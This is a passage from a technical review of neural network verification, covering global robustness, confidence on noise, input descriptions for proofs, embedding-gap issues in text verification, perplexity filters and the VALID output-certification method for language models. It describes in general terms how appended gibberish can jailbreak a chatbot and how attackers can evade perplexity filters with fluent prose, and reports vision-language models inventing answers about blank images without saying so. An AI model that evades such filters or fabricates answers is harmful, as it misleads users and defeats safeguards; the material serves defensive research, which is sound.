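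Splitting the box into cases can recover the lost precision, but it takes more time. Including noise is only part of why a global proof is slow. The global property compares two unknown inputs, which would take a lot of computation even if both had to be real digits.

### Searching the whole domain and sampling from it

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also compared VHAGaR's search of the whole domain with two sampling methods. One took the most confident failure among 70,000 images from a dataset, and the other took the average over 70,000 images of random noise. VHAGaR's lower bound, which comes from failures it has found, was on average 9.2 times the dataset figure and 25.6 times the noise figure.

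It is tempting to read the 9.2 as evidence that networks behave worse on inputs unlike their data. But sampling may also have missed bad cases that do resemble the data. One of the permitted changes helps to separate these explanations, because it paints a black square of fixed size at a fixed place and so leaves nothing to search for. Running each image once with the square and once without finds every failure in the dataset. Some results for digit networks, averaged over pairs of digits and given as percentages of the highest possible confidence, are:

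| Units in the network | Black square | Worst failure found by VHAGaR | Worst failure in the dataset | Average for random noise | Highest confidence in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 × 9, centre | 72 | 19 | 3 | 73 |
| 550 | 9 × 9, centre | 36 | 9 | 1.7 | 30 |
| 2,077 | 5 × 5, centre | 18 | 5 | 0.3 | 42 |
| 550 | 5 × 5, corner | 9 | 0 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 2,077 | 5 × 5, corner | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 42 |

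VHAGaR's worst images must lie outside the dataset, because a careless search of it can't explain the gap in these rows. The standard digit images have a black margin, so a black square in the corner changes almost nothing, and the worst failure in the dataset for the corner rows is 0. An image that changes class when the square is added must have something bright in that corner. No digit in the collection does, but a scanned form with a smudge or a ruled line near the edge might.

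The centre rows are harder to interpret. On the 550-unit network, VHAGaR's failures have a higher average confidence than any digit in the dataset, so they are at least unusual. On the other two networks, some real digits reach the confidence at which VHAGaR found failures, so digits that nobody has collected might fail in the same way. The 70,000 images are also the whole standard collection, which probably includes the networks' training images, and networks tend to do better on those than on new ones.

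The 25.6 ratio is less informative because it compares a worst case with an average. The average would be low even if a few noise images failed badly, and 70,000 draws from 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images are unlikely to include a rare failure. Neither ratio establishes that noise is to blame. A developer can learn more by looking at the failing images, since each of VHAGaR's lower bounds comes from an actual image.

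### Confidence far from the training data

Global properties with a confidence threshold ignore inputs on which the network is unsure. But they may still cover noise, because networks are not always unsure about static, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The threshold therefore doesn't settle whether meaningless inputs matter.

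A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. For almost any input x, the scaled input αx stays in one region once α is large enough, so each score has the form aα + b. The class with the largest a eventually has the highest score, and its lead grows without limit as α increases. For example, if two classes have scores 2α + 1 and 1.5α + 3, they tie at α = 4, and at α = 20 the first leads by 8, which gives it a confidence of 99.97 per cent. The theorem requires only a mild condition on the network, and it holds however far the input is from the training data.

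Pixel values can't grow forever, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues point out. They therefore measured the average confidence of image classifiers on blurred noise, and also on noise that a search had adjusted, by up to 0.3 of the full range in each pixel, to make the classifier as confident as possible. They then trained new networks with noise in half of each batch, penalising high confidence anywhere near each noise image:

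| Images the network classifies | Confidence on real test images, % | On noise, % | On adjusted noise, % | On adjusted noise after the new training, % | Test error before and after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1 | 46.3 | 100.0 | 16.2 | 0.51, 0.66 |
| House numbers | 98.0 | 72.0 | 100.0 | 10.1 | 3.53, 3.52 |
| Objects, 10 classes | 94.9 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 11.2 | 8.87, 8.44 |
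| Objects, 100 classes | 75.1 | 61.4 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 31.97, 32.24 |

The adjusted noise looks nothing like a digit or an object, yet the ordinary networks classified it with almost total confidence. A confidence threshold therefore does not exclude noise, which may partly explain why proven thresholds are so high.

The last column shows that training for low confidence on noise reduced these networks' accuracy almost not at all. Requiring the answer to stay the same near every input is a stronger demand, because it also limits how sharply the network can separate real digits, though by Leino and colleagues' theorem this need not reduce accuracy in principle. The new training also did not guarantee low confidence everywhere. In a harder test, Hein and colleagues scaled up random images until the network was 99.9 per cent confident, then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. The retrained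 house-number network was still more than 95 per cent confident on half of these images.

In later work, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks with high-dimensional inputs on eight datasets and found that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become stranger. The constant is close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, the network ends up near 10 per cent for each, which is harmless if the system ignores low-confidence answers. But if 90 per cent of the training scans were healthy, the network drifts towards "healthy" with 90 per cent confidence, and a system with an 80 per cent threshold would accept that answer.

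*Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains when each result applies. Networks with few inputs, an unbounded numerical output and no layers that rescale internal values tend to make extreme predictions. High-dimensional inputs and rescaling layers make a constant prediction more likely. The paper considers the constant more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurd one. Changing the network's design can also help. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that its score dominates those of the real classes far enough from the data. Like the 2018 theorem, this result concerns inputs that can grow without limit, so it has little bearing on static within the normal pixel range.

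### Blank images and other strange inputs in use

A camera with mud on its lens or a scanner that has failed produces an image with no useful information. Several studies from 2026 gave such images to vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, tested nine of these models with blank images. The Qwen3-VL models refused to answer in 93 to 98 per cent of cases, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72 per cent. In 28 per cent of all cases, the blank image affected the model but it still made up an answer, and 80 per cent of these answers gave no hint that the image was blank.

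A model's behaviour on one kind of meaningless image is a poor guide to its behaviour on another. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the larger Qwen3 model chose an "unknown" option for 81 per cent of heavily noised images, 5 per cent of blacked-out images and none of the questions without an image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced every X-ray with a single noise image or a single photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 1,599 times for the cat but only 840 times for the noise. When the models that normally used the image did answer, they always reported the finding as absent, so a failed scan would make the patient appear healthy. A comparison model that works from the image alone made the opposite error, reporting the finding as present in 77 per cent of cases with the noise image.

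*Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested models that choose a driving action from a picture of the road. One small model, SmolVLM, chose the same action in 90 per cent of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the road. Five larger models kept their action in at most 40 per cent of frames, although one of them disagreed with itself on identical images 79 per cent of the time, so its changes mean little. A changed action is not necessarily safe. The tests used only a handful of substitute images and prove nothing about other inputs, but they show that a guarantee limited to clear pictures of roads would leave out unclear images, which cars will meet.

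With text, a good deal of what looks like noise is legitimate, and a rule that discards improbable text would discard it too. A programming assistant reads error logs, tables exported from databases, encoded attachments, the output of other tools, and hashes, which are strings of letters and digits that identify files. A common type of hash has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values, so there is almost no chance of guessing a given one, yet developers paste them into prompts every day. One kilobyte of encrypted data written out as text can be any of about 10²⁴⁰⁰ strings, far more than the 10⁹⁰³ typical passages in the earlier illustration.

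A language model also takes its own earlier output as input. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any sequence can appear unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. If the model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of generating an odd token at each step, about one in ten answers would contain at least one within the first thousand tokens, and the model would continue from there.

Finally, an attacker chooses the input, so the fact that it is rare in ordinary use offers no protection.

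### Which inputs a guarantee may leave out

The argument of Mangal and colleagues works when a stable process supplies the inputs and nobody is trying to cause a failure. Whether it applies depends on the system and its users, so the assessor should begin by asking where the inputs come from. Many systems have several sources. For example, an assistant that summarises email reads both its user's requests and text from strangers, so the guarantee has to satisfy the strictest row that applies.

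| Who or what supplies the input | Strange inputs to expect | May the guarantee leave out noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Nature, through a sensor | Blocked lens, glare, a failed sensor that returns static or a constant image | Yes for patterns that the sensor cannot produce. No for its known faults, unless a separate check catches them. |
| Ordinary users | Typing errors, blurred photographs, pasted files, rare languages | Usually, if occasional failures are tolerable and the developer has evidence of what users send. Pasted data must stay in. |
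| Attackers | Anything that the system accepts | No. Only inputs that the system actually rejects may be left out. |
| Other software | Logs, encoded data, hashes, error messages, truncated files | Only inputs that a format check rejects. Looking like noise is not a reason. |
| The model's own earlier output | Repetition, garbled text, a mistake carried forward | Only sequences that the software prevents the model from writing. |

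## Limiting the guarantee to inputs the system can meet

Suppose a bank's digit reader takes its images from a scanner, and a separate check catches the scanner's known faults. The guarantee may then leave out noise, so the developer writes a description D of the inputs to keep and proves

for all x in D: P(x).

D may omit inputs that occur in use, and then the proof does not cover them. It may also contain inputs that never occur, which brings back some of the problems of a whole-domain proof. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues point out in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* that conventional software verification has the same problem. A proof needs a description that contains every feasible input, while a search for realistic counterexamples needs one that contains only feasible inputs. A description learned from data is not guaranteed to meet either requirement.

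### Ranges and neighbourhoods of known data

The simplest description is a lower and an upper limit for each input value, like the operating ranges of ACAS Xu. Verifiers accept such limits directly, but for images they exclude little. If the software blacks out a frame two pixels wide around every 28-by-28 image before the network runs, 576 pixels remain free, which leaves about 10¹³⁸⁷ possible images, nearly all of them noise. The restriction's one merit is that the software enforces it on every input, so nobody has to assume it holds.

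Most verification work on images instead takes a set of real images and proves the property in a small neighbourhood of each. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) found that, for handwritten digits, these neighbourhoods are too small to include new images. The largest change in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05 of the brightness range per pixel, but any two images of the same digit differ by considerably more than that in at least one pixel. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that neighbourhoods of 0.2 cover no test images either. Neighbourhoods that large can also contain images the network misclassifies. For one image of a 1, the 2022 paper found changes of at most 0.2 per pixel that made the network classify it as three other digits. A developer can still run a verifier on each new image as it arrives,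 but the result applies only to that image.

### Putting a generator in front of the network

A generative model can stand in for the list of real images. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use one generator G for each digit. It takes a list of random numbers z, called the latent input, and returns an image of that digit. Connecting its output to the classifier C gives one larger network, whose input is z. They call the classifier globally robust if, for each digit c,

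the probability, over random z, that C(G(z′)) = c for every z′ within ε of z is at least 1 − p.

The permitted change now applies to the latent input, so it can slant a 7 or thicken its stroke, which alters many pixels by large amounts. The definition depends on the quality of the generator. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, who identified 96 of them, so even a perfect reader would disagree with the generator's labels on a few images.

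Fijalkow and Gupta tested eight classifiers, all of which scored above 99 per cent on the standard test set. On images from a generator trained on the standard digits, the classifiers scored 97.8 to 99.6 per cent. On images from a generator whose training data also included rotated, sheared and shifted digits, they scored 92.8 to 97.7 per cent. Two generators trained on separate halves of a larger collection gave nearly the same scores, so Fijalkow and Gupta conclude that the choice of generator matters little if it is well trained. That holds for generators trained on the same kind of data, but the kind of data matters, since adding the altered digits lowered the scores by several points.

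Fijalkow and Gupta searched for counterexamples instead of checking their full property, and in under a minute they found pairs of close latent inputs with different answers. To estimate the probability to within about one percentage point, they would have had to run a verifier on each of 10,000 random latent inputs, and each run takes from dozens of seconds to a few minutes. At one minute each, that is a week of computing for one digit and one classifier. A developer can also write the distribution by hand, as a program that makes random choices, though it is easier to sample from such programs than to prove properties of them.

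In 2021, Toledo and colleagues used a generator inside actual proofs. Their method, DFV, usually takes its generator from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it. Training pushes the compressed numbers towards a standard normal distribution, so afterwards the rebuilding half, the decoder, turns random numbers into new images. DFV puts the decoder in front of the network under test and asks a verifier to prove

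for all z with every coordinate between −c and c: P(decoder(z)).

The decoder is an ordinary network, so existing tools can treat it and the network being verified as one. The value of c determines how much of the learned distribution the proof covers. Toledo and colleagues give 99.99994 per cent for c = 5, which is correct for a single latent number. With more latent numbers, all of them must lie within the limits at once, so coverage falls. At c = 3 the box holds 99.7 per cent of the distribution for one latent number, 99.5 per cent for two, and only 25 per cent for 512, the number in their largest models.

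They tried DFV with three verifiers, four tools that only search for counterexamples, two networks and 93 generative models. One network sorts small pictures of clothing, and one of its 20 properties requires that whenever the network labels a picture a sneaker, it ranks "sandal" above "shirt". The tools' counterexamples looked like static or blocks of grey without a decoder, but most looked somewhat like clothing with one.

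To measure this, Toledo and colleagues had a larger autoencoder rebuild each counterexample 100 times and scored how closely the results matched it. The median score rose from under 0.1 to above 0.6. But because the scoring model is an autoencoder, it may give higher scores to the kind of image that autoencoders produce. The counterexamples from DFV tended to score higher than real test images, which supports this.

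DFV also made some proofs possible. Without the decoder, no verifier proved any property of the clothing network. With the decoder in front of the network, one verifier, nnenum, produced 25 proofs over five runs of each of the 20 properties. However, the decoder had only two latent inputs and 24 hidden units, because some of the verifiers could not handle a larger one. The proofs therefore cover only a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space of images. A real photograph of a shoe will almost never lie exactly on that surface, even if it closely resembles an image that does. A developer could cover nearby images by also allowing a small change to every pixel, but the proof would be harder.

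The second network steers a drone from camera images and has more than 475,000 neurons, too many for the verifiers, so Toledo and colleagues only searched for counterexamples. The properties require the drone to steer nearly straight ahead when the network predicts a low risk of collision. They tried two generators, the second of them a generative adversarial network, which learns by trying to fool another network that separates real images from generated ones:

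| Generator in front of the drone network | Properties with a counterexample, of 10 | Counterexamples in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 |
| Variational autoencoder | 6 | 28 |
| Generative adversarial network | 2 | 9 |

The network is the same in every row, so the differences come from the description of the inputs. Adversarial generators tend to produce sharp images but miss some kinds of real image, while autoencoders cover more kinds but blur them. Where only the autoencoder led to a counterexample, either it drew a road that could not exist or the adversarial generator cannot draw some real roads. These results don't show which. Missing roads are the greater danger for a proof, because nothing in the result shows that they were left out.

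### Cutting the distribution at a chosen level

A decoder turns latent numbers into images but gives no direct way to compute how probable a given image is. A flow model does, because it can also turn an image back into its latent numbers. VeriFlow, a flow model by Abu Zaid and colleagues, consists mainly of layers that split their input into two halves, u and v, leave u unchanged, and replace v with v + m(u), where m is a small ReLU network. Subtracting m(u) undoes the step exactly. Such a layer preserves volume, so the probability density at an image is a constant times the density at its latent input. The most probable images therefore correspond exactly to the most probable latent inputs.

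For the latent inputs, they use a distribution whose density falls as the sum of the absolute values grows. The most probable region that holds a share q of all images then comes from

|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_d| ≤ r(q),

which is a set of linear limits that ReLU verifiers can process. If there are two latent numbers, each with a standard Laplace distribution, the share within r is 1 − (1 + r)e⁻ʳ, so r = 5.83 gives 98 per cent. The developer chooses the share and the formula gives the domain.

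Abu Zaid and colleagues tested this on digits reduced to 10 by 10 pixels, with classifiers of about 90 per cent accuracy. They set q at 1 per cent and searched for images that a classifier labels 7 or 8 with low confidence. The search found images that looked like sevens and eights. They also searched the unusual end of the distribution, excluding the most extreme 1 per cent, and found misshapen digits that the classifier labelled with high confidence. A user can act on that result because people might write such digits.

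For proofs, they checked that a classifier labels as 0 everything the flow for zeros produces from a set of latent inputs. ERAN, which passes approximate shapes through the network, and Marabou, an exact verifier, both finished within seconds on classifiers of one to fifteen layers. When the set of latent inputs grew, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a problem ERAN solved in 20 milliseconds. ERAN's shapes could not represent the whole region, so these proofs cover only part of the most typical 1 per cent.

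If the flow is accurate, only one real zero in a hundred falls in that region, so the proofs leave out at least 99 per cent of ordinary zeros. With 100 latent numbers and the Laplace distribution, raising the share from 1 to 99 per cent increases r from about 78 to about 125, and the volume the proofs must cover grows by a factor of 10²⁰. Proofs for the easier region are therefore weak evidence that the method will work at a share large enough for a safety argument.

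### Patterns of neuron activation

The network under test can also supply the description. Each ReLU unit is either on (its output is positive) or off, and images of the same digit switch many of the same units on and off. The 2022 paper by Geng and colleagues turns this into a specification. Their program runs all the training images of a digit through the network and lists every unit that is on in at least 99 per cent of them, and every unit that is off in at least 99 per cent. The list is the digit's activation pattern. An image follows the pattern if all the listed units are in the listed states. The proof must then show that

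for all x that follow the pattern for digit c: class(x) = c.

A verifier handles this condition easily because fixing a unit's state removes one of the two cases it would otherwise have to consider. The region also follows the shape the network has learned, which can be large and irregular.

The agreement level of 99 per cent is a choice. Adding up the paper's counts for the 10,000 test images gives:

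| Agreement needed to list a unit, % | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern, % | Times an image follows another digit's pattern | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern for 1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.5 | 208 | 99.0 |
| 99 | 78.2 | 24 | 84.5 |
| 95 | 29.2 | 1 | 40.2 |
| 90 | 7.8 | 0 | 11.1 |

Lowering the level shrinks the region because it adds units to the list, and an image must match all of them. At 100 per cent, the pattern for 1 covers nearly every 1 but is too loose. Marabou found counterexamples even when the images also had to stay within 0.2 of one real image. At 99 per cent, it proved that every image following the pattern gets the label 1, however far the image is from any real one. It also proved that no image can follow the patterns for two different digits.

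The summary of Geng and colleagues' paper gives a coverage of 84 per cent for the MNIST digits, but that figure is for the digit 1 alone. The proof they report is also for the pattern of 1. Coverage for all ten digits is 78 per cent, still far better than the neighbourhoods of training images, which cover nothing.

The 2024 paper by Geng and colleagues starts from such a pattern and removes units one at a time, keeping each removal if Marabou can still prove the property. For the digit 1, this cut the pattern from 745 units to 491 and raised the share of test images that follow it from 70 to 98.6 per cent. The shares for 0 and 4 reached 98.8 and 97.5 per cent. Each digit took more than 700 runs of the verifier, while removing random groups of units took about 30 runs and covered about 93 to 94 per cent. The starting 70 per cent for the digit 1 is well below the 84 per cent reported in 2022,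 though the method is meant to be the same, so a pattern's coverage seems to depend on details of the set-up.

These descriptions come from the network they help to verify, so they can include its mistakes. If a network has learned to treat any thin upright stroke as a 1, the pattern for 1 will include some carelessly written sevens, and the proof will show that the network labels them 1. At the 99 per cent level, 24 test images follow the pattern of a digit other than their own. Like a Lipschitz certificate, the proof shows that the network's answer is stable but doesn't show that it is correct.

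### Text and the embedding gap

For text, researchers often draw the region around vectors instead of words. A sentence encoder turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and is meant to place sentences with similar meanings close together. A small classifier then works on the vector, and the verifier proves that the classifier's answer stays the same throughout some region of the vector space. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study this method on two tasks: recognising medical questions, and recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The second task matters because some proposed laws would require a chatbot to answer that question truthfully.

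Most embedding vectors don't correspond to any sentence, which Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. The region around a sentence's vector can contain infinitely many other vectors but no other sentence that anybody will type. A verifier could then prove the model correct on every region, and the result would be vacuous because it would cover no new sentences that people will type.

The encoder can also put a sentence with the wrong meaning in a verified region. A language model rephrased one question in their data, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new sentence no longer asks whether the chatbot is human, but its vector may lie close to that of the original. If it lies inside a verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly treat it as asking that question.

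Casadio and colleagues therefore report both the share of regions for which the verifier succeeds and what they call generalisability, the share of a target set of sentences whose vectors fall inside the regions. The target set contains altered versions of the sentences in the data, with typing errors, missing or repeated words, or a new phrasing from a language model. Smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer sentences, so improving one number tends to worsen the other. Generalisability measures coverage of machine-made variations, and real users may phrase things in other ways.

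To improve both numbers, they build each region from sentences. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" they make six altered versions, compute vectors for all seven sentences, and enclose them in the smallest box. They also rotate the box to follow the direction in which the vectors spread. For example, an upright box around the two-dimensional vectors (0, 0), (1, 1.1), (2, 1.9) and (3, 3) has an area of 9. A box turned by 45 degrees can contain the same vectors with a length of 4.24, a width of 0.14 and an area of 0.6. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, rotating the box can reduce its volume enormously.

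If a box drawn around many sentences contains one from the wrong class, the program moves one side of the box just past it, choosing the side that cuts off the fewest sentences from the right class. Variations of the excluded sentence may still lie inside the box, and if they do, a classifier that labels them correctly cannot pass verification.

These boxes were easier to verify and more general than plain neighbourhoods, which Casadio and colleagues attribute partly to their better size and partly to their better shape. Training the classifier on the worst points inside the boxes helped further, and did more than adding altered sentences to the training data. Casadio and colleagues also recommend that people check the rephrasings, and that developers report how often sentences of the wrong class land in verified regions. Their proofs cover only the small classifier and not the much larger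 encoder, so the guarantee doesn't catch mistakes the encoder makes in placing a sentence.

### When the description leaves out 2 per cent

Suppose a description contains 98 per cent of the inputs that arrive in use, and a verifier has proved the property for all of it. Failures can then occur only outside D, so

P(failure) ≤ P(x is outside D) = 0.02.

For a system that handles a million inputs a day, the proof rules out this failure on 980,000 and gives no protection for the other 20,000. The proof would be the same whether the network failed on 1,000 of those or on all of them. Testing a random sample of real inputs will often support a failure bound below 2 per cent without any proof, so the proof is most valuable when D contains nearly all real inputs or the system can refuse those outside it. To bring the bound down to one failure in 10,000, D would have to contain 99.99 per cent of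 real inputs, and the developer would need evidence of that.

The missing inputs are also unlikely to be a random 2 per cent. A description learned from data tends to omit what was rare in the data, and networks tend to do badly on the same inputs. Suppose 4 per cent of the bank's customers write their sevens in a way that hardly appears in the training set, and all the missing inputs come from them. Then the description leaves out half of what those customers write. An attacker chooses the input, so the 2 per cent figure doesn't limit how often an attacker's inputs fall outside the description.

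### Rejecting inputs outside the description

The system can avoid this problem by checking each input and refusing any that lies outside D. If the check matches D exactly, then

for every possible input x: the system rejects x, or P(x) holds.

This guarantee covers the whole domain and assumes nothing about what people will send. It has the same form as the abstention rule of Leino and colleagues. If the description is poor, the guarantee still applies, but the system rejects legitimate inputs, which the developer can count. In the example above, the system would refuse 20,000 inputs a day, and people or another system would have to handle them.

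The available descriptions differ in how easily software can check them:

| Description | Check on each input | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | Compare each number with its limits | Leaves almost all noise in an image domain |
| Neighbourhoods of known images | Compare with every stored image | Rejects nearly every new image |
| Decoder or adversarial generator | Search for a generated image that matches exactly | Real images almost never match, and a looser match falls outside the proof |
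| Flow model | Run the model backwards and add up the absolute latent values | Errors in the learned distribution |
| Activation pattern | Read the units' states during the ordinary run | Coverage, and reliance on the network's own idea of the class |
| Text region | Compute the sentence's vector and see whether it lies in a verified box | Errors by the encoder |

The check must use exactly the numbers the network receives. If other software resizes or compresses an image after the check, the network may receive an input that the check would have rejected.

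Activation patterns suit this use well because checking them takes almost no computation. At the 99 per cent level of the 2022 paper, a digit classifier that rejected every image that matched no pattern would reject about 22 per cent of the test images. That is too many for most purposes, but the smaller patterns of 2024 would reject only 1 to 3 per cent of images of the three digits given above.

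Geng and colleagues also tried patterns on VGG-19, a photograph classifier too large to verify. They took photographs that the network classified correctly and that followed the pattern for their class, and made 100 altered versions of each that the network got wrong. The patterns rejected all of the altered versions. But each pattern covered only about 40 per cent of the training images of its class, and the attacks were designed only to change the label. An attacker who knows about the check could search for an altered image that also follows the pattern, and without a proof, we can't rule out that one exists.

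When no exact check exists, a developer can train a detector, a separate model that scores how foreign an input looks. An attacker can try to lower the score with small changes, so some researchers certify the detector too. They can use a Lipschitz bound, as with a classifier. If the score has Lipschitz constant K and an input's score exceeds the rejection threshold by m, no change smaller than m/K gets the input accepted. This certificate covers only altered copies of inputs that the detector already rejects, so it does not show that the detector rejects everything outside D.

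An imperfect detector also gives false alarms. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of the 20,000 inputs outside D and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the 980,000 inside. It then misses 1,000 inputs a day and refuses 28,800, of which 9,800 were covered by the proof. Failures can now affect at most about one in a thousand accepted inputs, provided that the detector still catches 95 per cent of the inputs outside D that arrive in use.

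For prompts, the usual detector is a filter for improbable text. A small language model computes the average surprise of a prompt of n tokens,

s = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(token | earlier tokens),

in bits per token, and the system rejects the prompt if s exceeds a threshold. Suppose ordinary text scores 3, random tokens score 15.6 and the threshold is 6. A string of random tokens fails on its own, but 20 random tokens after 200 tokens of ordinary prose give an average of only 4.1, and the prompt passes. Scoring each stretch of 20 tokens separately catches the string. It also catches a harmless file hash, whose 256 bits spread over 40 tokens give 6.4 bits per token.

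Attacks are usually rare, so most of the filter's alarms are false. If 100 prompts in a million are attacks, and the filter catches 99 of them but rejects 1 per cent of the harmless prompts, it refuses about 10,000 harmless prompts, and roughly one alarm in a hundred is real. An attacker can also avoid the filter by writing the attack in fluent prose. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, theorists have proved that no filter much weaker than the model behind it can catch every harmful prompt, because an attacker can disguise a request so that only the stronger model can decode it.

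Even a perfect filter of this kind would not make a proof over prompts practical. Every prompt of n tokens that passes a threshold of T bits per token has a probability of at least 2⁻ᵀⁿ under the small model. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 2ᵀⁿ prompts can pass. For 1,000 tokens and a threshold of 6 bits, that limit is about 10¹⁸⁰⁶, compared with 10⁴⁷⁰¹ prompts in the whole domain. The filter removes almost all prompts, but far too many remain to check one at a time, and no verifier described so far can handle a large language model over such a set. This is one reason to leave the prompts unrestricted and limit the outputs instead.

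## Bounding what a language model can output, whatever the prompt

A health service's chatbot should not explain how to commit tax fraud, but it may refuse a plain request and then comply when the user adds a string of meaningless symbols. The advice does as much harm as it would after a sensible question, although critics of whole-domain guarantees would exclude such a prompt as noise.

A guarantee specifies a set of inputs and a requirement on the output. Most of the properties described so far require the answer to stay the same when the input changes slightly. That requirement means little when the input is noise, because there is no right answer to preserve. A rule that forbids certain answers makes sense for any prompt. It also applies to each prompt separately, so a filter can allow the carrot cake prompt and block the pipe bomb prompt without breaking the rule.

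### Certificates for answers

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, turn such a rule into a mathematical guarantee. A language model L writes its answer y to a prompt x one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer, L(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An atomic certificate for one answer y is a number ε_y such that

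for every prompt x: L(y|x) ≤ ε_y.

A domain certificate uses a single number ε for a whole set F of forbidden answers:

for every prompt x and every y in F: L(y|x) ≤ ε.

The prompts are all token sequences of any length. F, the set of forbidden outputs, need not contain everything off topic. To decide whether a text belongs in F, Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone would try to obtain it and whether it could harm users, the operator or other people. Tax fraud advice belongs in F, but "The sky is blue" repeated three times does not. A love poem is harmless, but an operator might still forbid it because answering thousands of requests for poems would cost money.

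To choose ε, they imagine a system that handles ten requests a second and whose operator could tolerate one forbidden answer a year. The system would receive about 315 million requests in that year, so ε should be around 10⁻⁹.

### How VALID enforces the bound

Nobody has a useful ε for an ordinary large model, because a prompt that asks it to repeat a sentence can make almost any sentence likely. The only safe value is 1, which guarantees nothing. Emde and colleagues' procedure, VALID, therefore adds a second, much smaller model, the guide G. They train the guide from scratch on permitted text only, so it gives very low probability to text about other subjects. The guide scores an answer without receiving the prompt, so an attacker can't change the score of a given answer by rewording the request.

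VALID works in three steps:

1. The main model L writes an answer y of N tokens to the prompt x.
2. If log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, the system returns y. The threshold k is in bits per token.
3. Otherwise the system discards y and tries again, up to T times in all, and then abstains.

Writing M for the complete system, the theorem is

for every prompt x and every answer y: M(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · T · G(y).

On any one try, the main model writes y with probability L(y|x). The system returns y only if it passes the test in step 2, and passing means that L(y|x) is at most 2ᵏᴺ · G(y). One try therefore returns y with at most that probability, and adding up T tries gives the bound. The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt, including noise. The proof also uses nothing about how L works inside, so the theorem applies to a model of any size, whereas verification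 is already difficult for a network of a few thousand units.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the scores with two invented answers. The main model gives every token of both answers a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in the permitted answer and 0.01 in the forbidden one. With 20 tokens, a threshold of 2 bits per token and one try, the theorem multiplies the guide's probability by 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹²:

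| | Permitted answer | Forbidden answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the main model | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Probability under the guide | about 10⁻²⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Bound for every prompt | about 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10⁻²⁸ |
| Log ratio, bits per token | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Result at a threshold of 2 | Accepted | Rejected |

The bound for the permitted answer is a million times higher than that answer's probability under the main model, so it doesn't restrict that answer. The bound for the forbidden answer is a hundred million times lower.

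If an attacker finds a prompt that raises the main model's probability for the forbidden answer to 0.9 per token, the main model would write that answer about one time in eight. But VALID would reject it every time, because its ratio to the guide's score rises too. VALID accepts the forbidden answer only if the main model gives it at most 0.04 per token, four times the guide's figure. The attacker therefore has to make the main model less likely to write the answer, and the probability of getting it through is at most 10⁻²⁸.

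The same cap can block good answers. The guide doesn't receive the question, so it can assign a low probability to an answer that the question makes obvious. If the main model gave the permitted answer a probability of 0.3 per token, the log ratio would be 2.6 bits, and VALID would reject it.

At 2 bits per token, the bound shrinks as the answer gets longer only if the guide's average probability per token is below one quarter. Above that, the bound for a long answer exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing.

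### Three experiments

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects. For Shakespeare's plays and computer science news, the main model was Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model that they trained further on each subject. For medical questions, it was Meta's Llama-3-8B. The guides had 34 million, 109 million and 184 million parameters. The forbidden samples included film reviews, newsgroup posts on other subjects and general-knowledge answers. For Shakespeare, they also included an old translation of the Bible because its language is similar.

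With the threshold set so that the system wrongly refused 10 per cent of the permitted answers, 95 per cent of the forbidden answers had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three experiments. That bound is less impressive on its own than it sounds, because any particular long text has a tiny probability. Even the permitted answer in the worked example has a probability of only 10⁻²⁰. The bound does limit an attacker who tells the system to repeat a particular text, but it doesn't show that the system behaves better than the main model on other prompts.

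Emde and colleagues therefore also compare each bound with the probability that the main model gives the same answer after an ordinary prompt. For medical questions, 99 per cent of the forbidden answers had a bound at least a million times lower, and the median bound was lower by a factor of 10²⁴. Those answers came from a dataset. With forbidden answers that the main model wrote itself, the median improvement at the same refusal rate was larger, but for more than a tenth of the answers the bound was no improvement at all:

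| Permitted answers wrongly refused, % | Median forbidden answer: powers of ten by which the bound is lower | Tenth percentile of forbidden answers: powers of ten by which the bound is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −198 |
| 5 | 18 | −42 |
| 10 | 33 | −8 |
| 20 | 50 | 3 |
| 50 | 89 | 15 |

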